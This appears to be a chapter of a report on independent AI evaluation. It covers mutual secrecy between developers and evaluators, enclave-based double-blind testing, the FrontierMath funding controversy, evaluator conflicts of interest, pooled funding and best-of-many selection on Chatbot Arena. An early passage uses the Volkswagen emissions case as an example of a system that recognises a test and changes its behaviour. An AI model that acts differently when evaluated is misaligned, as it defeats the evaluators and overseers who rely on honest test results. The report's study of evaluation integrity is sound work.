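### The mutual privacy problem

The developer wants to hide its model and the evaluator wants to hide its test, but the test has to run on the model. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. In their definition, there is a privacy problem if one side needs information that the other wants to keep from it, and the problem is mutual if this is true in both directions.

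Model owners want to protect the model's weights, design, training data and the details of its safeguards, but evaluators may need some of these to understand their results. Evaluators also need to know exactly which version they are testing, because otherwise a company could submit a cautious version for the test and sell a different one.

The second overlap is less obvious, because a developer has no real need to read the questions. But it does need to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling the model securely. The simplest way to check is to watch what the evaluator does, which also reveals the questions.

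Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Bucknall and colleagues compare AI testing with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars used clues such as speed and steering-wheel position to recognise an official test, then changed the engine's behaviour. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

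But keeping a test secret from the developer can make it worse. After METR, then called ARC, examined one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic staff said they could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. They would still rather give evaluators more information about the model than give developers more information about the test, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering things the company already knew. That seems reasonable for a test meant to check the company's own claims, but cooperation probably matters more in an early search for faults, where both sides want to find as many as possible.

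### Testing by a neutral body

One way round the problem is to give both the model and the questions to a third organisation that both sides trust. This needs no new technology, but Bucknall and colleagues expect it to be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control over testing.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, launched a programme of this kind in July 2026. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, researchers can supply datasets and developers can volunteer models, which NIST tests on "blind" data that the developers have not seen. Researchers learn how leading models perform on their problem without running the test themselves, and developers learn how their models compare with others on the same data and measures. NIST publishes the results and handles both data and models as controlled unclassified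 information, a US government category for unclassified material that still needs protection.

The programme's first three tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and NIST says they test how well models analyse images. In the first of four phases, NIST will accept only a very limited number of outside tests and models while it works out its procedures. It warns against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

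AITE protects test questions from being copied from the web and from being logged by developers, as long as the models run on computers that the developers do not control. A host that sends its questions to a developer's API exposes them just as any other evaluator would. The programme's main weakness is that it depends on voluntary participation. A company that refuses to let outside evaluators hold its weights may refuse NIST too. The first tasks also have little to do with the dangers that most concern AI safety researchers.

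### Cryptography and encrypted hardware

Other proposals would replace trust in an intermediary with technical guarantees. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to show that a particular model produced a set of answers, while keeping the weights secret. Producing such a proof for a large model takes far more computing than running the model. The auditing schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed also let the developer see the whole test. They knew of no work on proving that a company is not logging questions, which is harder because anyone who has received a text can copy it.

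Secure enclaves are closer to practical use. An enclave is a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. Each chip uses secret numbers built in by the manufacturer to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can then check that the signature came from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software they expected.

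Trask and colleagues describe how to use an enclave for what they call a double-blind evaluation. One side rents the machine, which lets it switch the machine off but gives it no other privilege. Both sides check the fingerprint. The developer then sends in the encrypted model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator sends in the questions and the scoring code.

Each side also has to approve the other's code, in case it copies secrets out of the enclave. Since the code may contain trade secrets, its owner can hide parts of it. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send data anywhere. Once both sides agree, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever side they have chosen.

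Encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required, according to a figure Trask and colleagues take from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. Staff time is the larger burden, because lawyers have to draw up agreements and engineers have to review code for each test.

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. OpenMined is a non-profit that makes software for this kind of joint work. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked anything. In 2026 Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret, in the same general way. AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, used prompts from the AILuminate reserve, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used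 for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

That guarantee was weaker than it sounds, which AVERI knew and accepted. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not work together against them. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, the company the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of the code for running Gemini was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved operations.

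Trask and colleagues disclose all of these limits, but all of them work for organisations that took part, and half of the 30 list Google as an affiliation. The pilot is good evidence that a large developer's lawyers and security staff will agree to such a test, but weaker evidence that Google could not have read the questions. An enclave on another company's cloud would be more convincing on that point. The pilot used a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models would need many linked machines.

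Hosting companies can run into trouble even when they use enclaves. One of the three hosts that OpenRouter dropped was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves, according to Miller's *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed an agreement with OpenMined to work on secure evaluations.

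### The objection to private tests

Methods that hide test questions from developers tend to hide them from the public too. The public therefore can't audit a private benchmark's tasks, as several groups did with SWE-bench, to find errors in the answer key or questions that favour one company's models.

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, acknowledge the problem for their own benchmark. They work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. Their benchmark has 128 office tasks, such as answering questions from spreadsheets and databases. They keep the tasks secret but publish nearly everything else: the procedure, working code, the exact requirements for each model's host, made-up examples for trying out the code, and overall results.

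These disclosures let readers catch some kinds of error. The same model, with the same weights, scored 26.12 when run by one hosting company and 62.25 when run by another. The first host accepted at most four images per request, although some tasks had thirteen, and the second cut off long answers. Because the requirements are public, readers can see that neither host fully met them, so neither score reflects the model alone.

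Stenstrom and colleagues also acknowledge that they ran each system only once, that they have no human scores for comparison, and that four of their seven groups of tasks no longer separate the leading models. They withhold the name of one model's host, whose terms forbid benchmarking, and say that outsiders could not reproduce that model's result even in principle.

This candour makes the work easier to judge, but the main objection still stands. Most of the faults in SWE-bench Verified were in individual tasks, and nobody could find such a fault in IB² from its procedure, code or overall scores. Readers therefore have to trust the company's own checks of the 128 tasks.

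Private test writers could let outsiders check the quality of their questions while keeping the current test secret. They could let independent experts inspect a random sample of questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate they find. They could also release old questions once they have replaced them, so that readers can judge the work for themselves. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a body that would accredit evaluators, and less secrecy for tests on less sensitive subjects. All of this takes money, and a test writer who publishes a high error rate may lose users to a competitor who doesn't publish one.

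### Questions that could help an attacker

Some tests in biology and computer security stay private because a person could read the questions and misuse them, even if no model ever trained on them. For example, to find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, evaluators may have to write down what that person would need to know. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a leak of such a test could have large consequences for national security.

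Who can see the test questions depends on why they are secret. Someone worried about contamination wants to hide them from the developer above all, but could show them to any other trustworthy reader. If the worry is misuse, the questions cannot go on the open web, but their owner may be willing to show them to the developer's biosecurity staff, who need to know what the model got right in order to fix it.

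Dangerous information in a test also changes which protections are useful. Canary strings have no effect on a human reader. New questions restore a contaminated benchmark, but they cannot undo a leak of dangerous information. Because that information is still dangerous after a test is retired, evaluators cannot publish the test then, and readers may never get to audit it. The model's answers also need protection, since a correct answer to a question about making a weapon is more dangerous than the question.

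Many tests have both problems. The AILuminate prompts in the Google pilot covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards as well as cyberattacks, and MLCommons also wanted to keep them out of training data. The enclave was meant to hide both prompts and replies from Google, which helps with both problems. But if a model gives a dangerous answer in such a test, the developer cannot see what went wrong unless the evaluator reveals it, and the evaluator can no longer rely on a prompt it has revealed to test that developer's next model.

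## Who pays: sponsored benchmarks and paid evaluators

AI developers pay for outside testing mainly by commissioning benchmarks from research groups and hiring evaluators to examine particular models. The money supports work that universities and charities could rarely afford alone, but it also gives developers some influence over the people who judge them. Free credits, job offers and friendships can give developers similar influence.

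### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, and no model at the time could solve more than 2 per cent of them. The first version of Epoch's paper did not name OpenAI, which was paying for the work.

On 20 December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the benchmark's problems. The same day Epoch revised its paper to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", so readers learned of OpenAI's sponsorship only once it had set a record on the test. Many of the mathematicians had not known either. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, citing an online post, reports that they had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and that most believed only Epoch would use them.

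In January 2025, Epoch AI explained the arrangement more fully in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, stating that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. (The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.) Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or solutions with anyone else.

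| | OpenAI | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 250 problems | Problems and solutions | No copy unless OpenAI agrees |
| 50 held-out problems | Problems only | No copy unless OpenAI agrees |

OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could therefore practise on most of the test. It had agreed not to train models on the material, which ruled out the most obvious abuse, but the agreement was only verbal and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping to it. A developer can also gain an advantage without training on the problems. Its engineers can run each new checkpoint on them and keep whichever changes raise the score, which gradually fits the model to the test.

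Epoch's safeguard, the held-out set, was still unfinished in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that Epoch had kept a separate set of problems private, but its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that Epoch was still developing one. Epoch's official account matched Glazer's. Epoch therefore had no finished held-out set to check OpenAI's score against when OpenAI announced it.

Even a finished set of 50 held-out problems could reveal only large discrepancies. A model that solved 25 per cent of the 250 shared problems without any special advantage should also solve 12 or 13 of the 50. Only a score of five or fewer would be low enough to reasonably rule out chance. Epoch also planned to give OpenAI the text of the held-out problems, and a company with the text can pay mathematicians to solve them.

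Besiroglu apologised for the secrecy, writing that "we should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent". Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. But the contract had always allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, so the restriction on public disclosure doesn't explain why so many of them didn't know.

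Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. These changes affected disclosure but not OpenAI's ownership of the 300 problems. By then, OpenAI had commissioned a further set of harder problems.

### Whether o3's score was sound

Epoch and OpenAI kept the sponsorship quiet, as Epoch admits, but the public record does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Glazer said he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch could not vouch for it without testing the model on held-out problems.

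In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, and it solved only about 10 per cent of the problems. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used better software around the model, given it more computing time, or run it on a different selection of problems. OpenAI's figure came from an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch's from a later set of 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December.

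The lower score is poor evidence that OpenAI cheated, though some people took it that way. OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's set, so a model that had memorised them should have done well on both tests. The gap is better evidence that a headline score can depend heavily on how the developer runs the test.

Models have since scored far above both figures. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath by September 2026. A score of 25 per cent in December 2024 now looks like an early step in a real and very rapid improvement, although we cannot tell from later models' scores what o3 had seen.

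The mathematicians had grounds for complaint even if the score was legitimate. Someone may be glad to help the public measure AI but not want to help OpenAI build it, and contributors who did not know who owned the problems could not consider this when deciding whether to take part.

### How evaluators get paid

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, sets very different terms for its own benchmarks. It keeps some private tasks to itself. It runs others on developers' behalf, but withholds the solutions and reports only overall scores so that developers cannot work on particular questions. Developers may not train on any of the material. A sponsor that wants a credible test could accept similar terms, although it would get less help improving its model.

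An evaluator that tests a model before release usually keeps its own questions, but it may want the developer to hire it again. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its outside assessors direct payment, free or subsidised use of its models, or both, and that some decline. OpenAI says that it never makes payment depend on the results, though it does review assessors' work before they publish it.

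That rule stops a company from paying more for a good report, but not from withholding future contracts after a bad one. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 for each assessment and expects four a year from one developer. It will get the full $200,000 for a damaging report, but if the developer then goes elsewhere, it loses the other $600,000. Without lying, its staff may describe an uncertain result a little more gently than they otherwise would.

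Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from the developers they test. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), because it thinks evaluation should grow into an established industry that pays people properly. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as any grants or investments outside its evaluation contracts from organisations it tests or expects to test. A fee for a specific piece of work is easier for readers to interpret than a general gift, because they know what the developer paid for.

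METR takes no money from AI companies. It relies on donations from individuals, foundations and pooled charitable funds, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, or made at their direction. However, it accepts free use of the companies' models, which it describes as "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes, and developers generally charge by the token.

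SecureBio falls between the two. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it states in every public report which applies. Charging only for costs leaves it with less profit to protect than charging a market rate would. But an organisation can still come to depend on this money, since the costs may include the salaries of the staff who carry out the assessment.

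| Evaluator | What developers provide | What the evaluator could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A market rate for the work | Future contracts |
| SecureBio | The cost of some assessments | Help with its costs |
| METR | Free use of models, but no money | Access and free tokens |
| Accenture, for Anthropic | Direct funding | A much larger business relationship |

In the newest arrangement, listed last in the table, Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the evaluations directly, but said when announcing the arrangement that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, neither of which was available yet.

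Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it could survive losing this work. In that respect it depends on Anthropic less than a small non-profit would. But it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and evaluators who found a serious fault in Anthropic's models might embarrass colleagues who had chosen to rely on those models. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should neither hold shares in the company they evaluate nor depend on it financially. How well Accenture meets the second condition depends on whether readers consider the whole firm or only the part that Anthropic pays for.

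### Free credits and future access

Free credits can create a conflict of interest even though the evaluator can't spend them on anything else, because testing agents uses so many tokens. If a group gives a model 200 tasks and makes ten attempts at each, at $20 an attempt, one round of testing costs $40,000. Comparing five models under two sets of conditions would cost $400,000, which would pay for several researchers.

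Credits used up in a single assessment create little dependence. But METR uses its free tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a company that withdrew them could disrupt work unrelated to its own models. The same could happen to a university group, so a doctoral student who plans three years of experiments around one company's model may worry about criticising that company in the first year.

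Developers can influence evaluators without threatening them. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators need good relations with developers to get access to future models, and may therefore feel pressure to avoid findings that could endanger that access. Bad publicity adds to the pressure, because a company harmed by one frank report may be less willing to let outsiders produce another. Refusing payment does not remove this problem, since METR, which takes none, needs access to unreleased models as much as Apollo does.

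Long-term agreements could reduce an evaluator's dependence on the company that gives it credits. If the company promised a fixed quantity of credits for three years, whatever the evaluator published, the evaluator could criticise the company without risking that support until the agreement was close to renewal. An evaluator can also buy credits to test published models and save its free ones for tests that need the developer's cooperation.

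### Shares, jobs and friendships

A conflict of interest can also come from an evaluator's own finances or personal life. The simplest case is an evaluator who owns shares in the company they are testing and could lose money if they report bad results. This will probably come up often. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that some people with the right skills will have worked for AI companies, and that they usually have to wait before they can sell their shares.

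People also move between evaluators and developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, describes an assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. METR filled in the standard checklist from AEF-1 and correctly answered "No" to the question of whether any evaluator also worked for the company. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own published disclosures, which went further than the checklist required.

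Readers learned about the job talks from the disclosure, but could not tell from it whether the talks had influenced the assessment. METR could have avoided the question by replacing that person. Bak-Coleman also mentions a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a report that covered OpenAI, and another who advised OpenAI before helping to write an outside evaluation of GPT-4o. He does not show that either of them changed a finding. A former employee may favour old colleagues, resent them, or know where to look for problems.

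A tie to a competitor can bias an evaluator against the company it tests, and readers who check only for ties to that company would miss it. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, became an outside assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still has that stake, one of Goodfire's owners could benefit from a report that made OpenAI look bad. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

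Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff are harder to list on a form than financial ties. In a report on Anthropic, METR disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It added that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre where some AI company staff also had desks. Social ties and shared offices can help evaluators exchange useful technical information with developers and get quick answers to questions, but they also make it harder to write a damning report about people the evaluators see regularly.

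### The dispute over METR

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators such as METR much the same access as employees. He compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot do this job because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic could take away any power it has.

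On the first point, Gyges relies largely on METR's own disclosures and compares METR with an accounting firm. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, but METR's staff have no such legal duty. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the results. This would be a useful test of how serious these ties are.

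Gyges points out that tokens are the main product AI companies sell, so an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth is accepting something valuable even if it never resells them. This is a reason for evaluators to publish the market value of their free credits, so that readers can compare them with cash payments.

Gyges also traces METR's charitable funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI safety work. Its main donors have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR later split off. METR appears to have mostly ended that connection, but it recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at RAND, a research institute. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for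 METR but admits to having no proof.

These links show how few people and donors the field depends on. They are weaker evidence about METR's findings, because each step gives somebody another chance to decide independently. A donor with Anthropic shares may also want an honest warning if the company is about to cause a catastrophe. Still, refusing donations from company employees does not by itself exclude money from people who own part of those companies. A full disclosure policy would also cover large donors' investments.

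People who defend close ties usually argue that hardly anyone else is qualified. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, estimated in January 2026 that perhaps a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of leading AI models. They put METR's staff at 21 to 50, and Gyges puts it at about 35. If METR excluded everyone who had recently worked at an AI company or had close friends at one, it might lose many of the people who best understand how these companies work.

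This is a good reason to let such people contribute, but not to let them do the whole job. A former OpenAI employee could explain how the company's training system works, while a colleague with no ties to the company decides how serious a fault is. Scarcity also supports Gyges's second complaint. An organisation of 35 people, only some of whom evaluate models, can examine particular risks at Anthropic but can hardly supervise a company with thousands of employees.

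The bank comparison fails mainly because of the third complaint. A bank cannot send its government supervisor away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR called its early tests informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with the companies. Gyges praises METR's professionalism and does not identify a finding that METR softened. Gyges's objection is the narrower one about how far people can rely on an evaluator that a company invites, and it is largely right.

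### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied the effects of sponsorship for decades. A 2017 review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different kinds of funding (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*). Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27 per cent more likely to report that the product worked, and 34 per cent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

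The first figure means that if 50 of 100 independently funded studies found a benefit, about 64 of 100 company-funded studies would. The sponsored studies were generally no worse by the usual measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, so careless or fraudulent research does not seem to explain the difference. A company can get a better result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, choosing a favourable measure of success, or leaving a disappointing study unpublished.

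AI developers can similarly choose which tests to sponsor, which model to offer for comparison and which results to announce. Medicine therefore gives good reason to expect that sponsorship affects AI evaluation even if everyone follows the rules. It also suggests that checking each test for technical errors will not be enough, because the bias may come from the choice of tests.

However, the 27 per cent figure does not apply to AI evaluations. The result a manufacturer wants from a drug trial is obvious, but the result an AI company wants can be hard to identify. A high score on FrontierMath helps to sell a model, but a high score on a hacking test could impress customers or oblige the company to delay a launch. A company may also commission a safety test because it wants to find problems before its customers do.

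Researchers can also repeat many AI tests far more cheaply than a clinical trial. Epoch could test the released o3 itself within days, whereas a competing drug trial may take years and need hundreds of patients. Such checks are possible only for models that outsiders can use, and they come too late to influence a decision to release one. AI researchers also don't have hundreds of comparable studies, some sponsored and some not, from which to measure the effect of sponsorship.

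According to Bak-Coleman, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Under a similar rule, an evaluator writing in December 2026 would have to disclose a job that ended in early 2023. When the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, they also treat ties to a competitor as conflicts of interest. Panel members with such a tie may join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations it affects. AI evaluators could use this approach to keep scarce experts involved when they have conflicts, without letting them decide the conclusion.

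### Recusal, bans and income limits

Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation it is evaluating, meaning that they take no part in the work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) endorses a similar rule that also covers people whose immediate family own shares in the company.

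Recusal works well for share ownership, which is easy to define and usually affects only a few people. It works less well for a shared office, where nearly everyone has the same conflict, and it cannot help if the whole organisation depends on one developer's credits. Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for job moves. Someone leaving a developer would have to wait before evaluating it, and an evaluator would have to wait before joining a company they had tested. The second rule would deal with job talks during an assessment, but it might also discourage people from becoming evaluators if it closed off better-paid work for a year or two.

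Another remedy is to stop evaluators selling advice to the companies they test. In the early 2000s the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose accounts it audited. When signs of fraud appeared, Koivula and Tlaie write, Andersen looked the other way to keep a valuable client. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI, so that an evaluator that finds a fault does not also sell the developer the repair.

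A strict ban would need a clear definition of advice. When OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its tests of gpt-oss, they recommended improvements, some of which made the tests better. Such recommendations are part of a useful assessment. A separate contract to carry out the recommendations is dangerous, because the evaluator would later have to judge its own work and would earn more by finding problems it knew how to fix.

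Regulators can also limit how much of an evaluator's income comes from one client. The international ethics code for accountants sets a threshold of 15 per cent of a firm's fees for any one client of certain kinds, such as a listed company. If a client's fees exceed that threshold for two years in a row, the firm needs an additional outside review, and after five years it generally has to give up the client.

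AI evaluators would struggle to meet that limit. An evaluator funded entirely by developers' fees would need at least seven clients paying roughly equal amounts. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside evaluators at the start of 2026, while developers such as Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Most evaluators would therefore need substantial income from donors or governments. A limit would also have to count free credits at their market price, or developers could avoid it by paying evaluators in credits.

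### Pooled funds

Under all of these rules, developers still choose who tests them. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their investments and could go to another agency if the first did not give them the top rating. Agencies that gave honest ratings risked losing business, and investments full of risky mortgages ended up with the top rating.

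Under a pooled fund, developers would still pay, but somebody else would choose the evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $100 billion would pay $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, pick the evaluators, pay them and make them rotate between companies after a set period. An evaluator could then publish a harsh report without fear of losing its next job, provided that the people running the fund valued accuracy.

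The proposal relies on companies joining voluntarily. Koivula and Tlaie would start the fund through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body the developers belong to. That would be quick, but a company unhappy with its evaluators could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the board still needs Meta to add more when the money runs low.

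They therefore want a law that makes companies pay. One body would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed fund, with no developer or evaluator on its board, would assign and pay them. In the United States, companies already pay compulsory fees to the board that oversees their auditors, and drug makers pay fees that help fund the government's review of new medicines. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations in the evaluation business, which stand to gain from compulsory funding. But these examples show that governments can collect money from an industry without letting each company choose its own inspector.

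Brundage and colleagues are more cautious. They found so little evidence about which payment model works best that they recommended more research instead of choosing one. They also consider payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, and by businesses that use AI in sensitive work.

One of the few direct experiments took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly placed some factories under a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

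The result is encouraging for pooled funds, although the experiment changed several things at once and the extra checks may explain much of the result. It is also easier to take a second reading from a chimney than to confirm a judgement about whether an AI model is safe, and the factories could not easily hide their chimneys. Even if a fund paid evaluators well, an AI company would still decide which model they could test and for how long, unless the law or a contract guaranteed access.

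## How developers' choices shape published scores

Before the public sees a score, the developer has usually chosen which version of the model to test, what settings to use and which results to release. A developer can make all of these choices for ordinary engineering reasons, without intending to mislead, but they can change a score by more than the gap between competing models.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

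Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of AI models that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023. In each "battle", a visitor types any question, gets replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula also used to rank sports teams. The formula gives each AI model a strength, π, and the chance that model A beats model B is π_A / (π_A + π_B). Arena converts these strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53 votes in 100, and one with a 100-point lead about 64.

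Developers can also enter unreleased models under codenames. According to LMArena, as the organisation was called for a while, this helps them "experiment and learn about what to release publicly". In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much developers used this option. They combined records of 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find the unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 more battles from the site between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' own answers about who had made them.

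"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta on Arena's main ranking in March 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for questions about images. Google had 10 on the main ranking, and Reka, a small developer, had one. The paper found none from a university.

Arena privately told each developer how its variants had scored and published scores only for released models. A developer could therefore test many variants and release the one that scored highest. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they do not know how Meta chose among its variants. But choosing the highest score would inflate the published result even if all 27 variants were equally good.

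### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Equally good variants get slightly different scores because they face different questions, voters and opponents. If these errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, a single score will be more than 20 points too high only about 2.3 per cent of the time. The chance that none of 27 scores is too high by that much is 0.97725^27, or about 54 per cent. At least one variant will therefore score more than 20 points above its true rating nearly half the time.

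The average error in the best score is

10 × ∫ z · 27 φ(z) Φ(z)^26 dz ≈ 10 × 2.00 = 20 points

Here φ(z) is the normal density and Φ(z) is the chance that one error falls below z standard deviations. The same calculation for other numbers of variants gives:

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, if the standard deviation is 10 points | If it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
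| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 7.7 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 11.2 |

Ten points is a realistic standard deviation for a new model's score. When the model faces evenly matched opponents whose ratings are well known, its score after n votes has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, which is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. Most of them work at Cohere, which develops AI models. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each plus or minus about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

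Arena correctly objects in *Our response* that the margins for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is no more than statistical noise. But a developer that publishes only the higher score takes advantage of that noise. Arena itself estimates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which matches the bottom right of the table. The two sides therefore agree about the mechanism and disagree mainly about the size of its effect.

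Arena has the stronger argument about the size of the gain. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing more variants produced much larger gains, but their April 2025 paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. As Arena points out, they also chose how much the variants differed. Because the variants differed in quality, part of the gain came from finding a better model.

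Arena considers that part a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. The more the variants differ in quality, the more of the gain is real. If the 27 variants' true ratings also had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score would be about 28 points above the average variant's rating, with about 14 points due to a better model and 14 due to luck.

Arena adds that the effect of luck disappears as people vote on the released model, but this happens slowly if Arena pools the old votes with the new. A model with 3,000 votes from before its release would still have 60 per cent of the excess that luck added to its score after 2,000 new votes. Developers also tend to advertise their rankings at launch, when the excess is largest.

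### Who gets the voters' questions

Testing on Arena also gives developers data. Arena has to send each question to the model, so a developer that runs the model on its own computers can keep every question. Developers whose models run on someone else's computers could ask Arena for only 20 per cent of the data from their battles.

Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data by looking at the battles its models had appeared in. OpenAI received 20.4 per cent and Google 19.2 per cent. All 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models, whose makers release more than the weights, received 8.9 per cent. Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34 per cent of battles in a single day, while no Reka model ever appeared in more than 3.3 per cent.

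Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent of battles, and that its critics had arrived at 8.8 per cent by leaving out models such as Llama. The published estimates for the two groups of open models add up to 38.6 per cent, so the two sides differ little on this point. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. This is reasonable for a popular website, but it gives more data to the companies that are already ahead.

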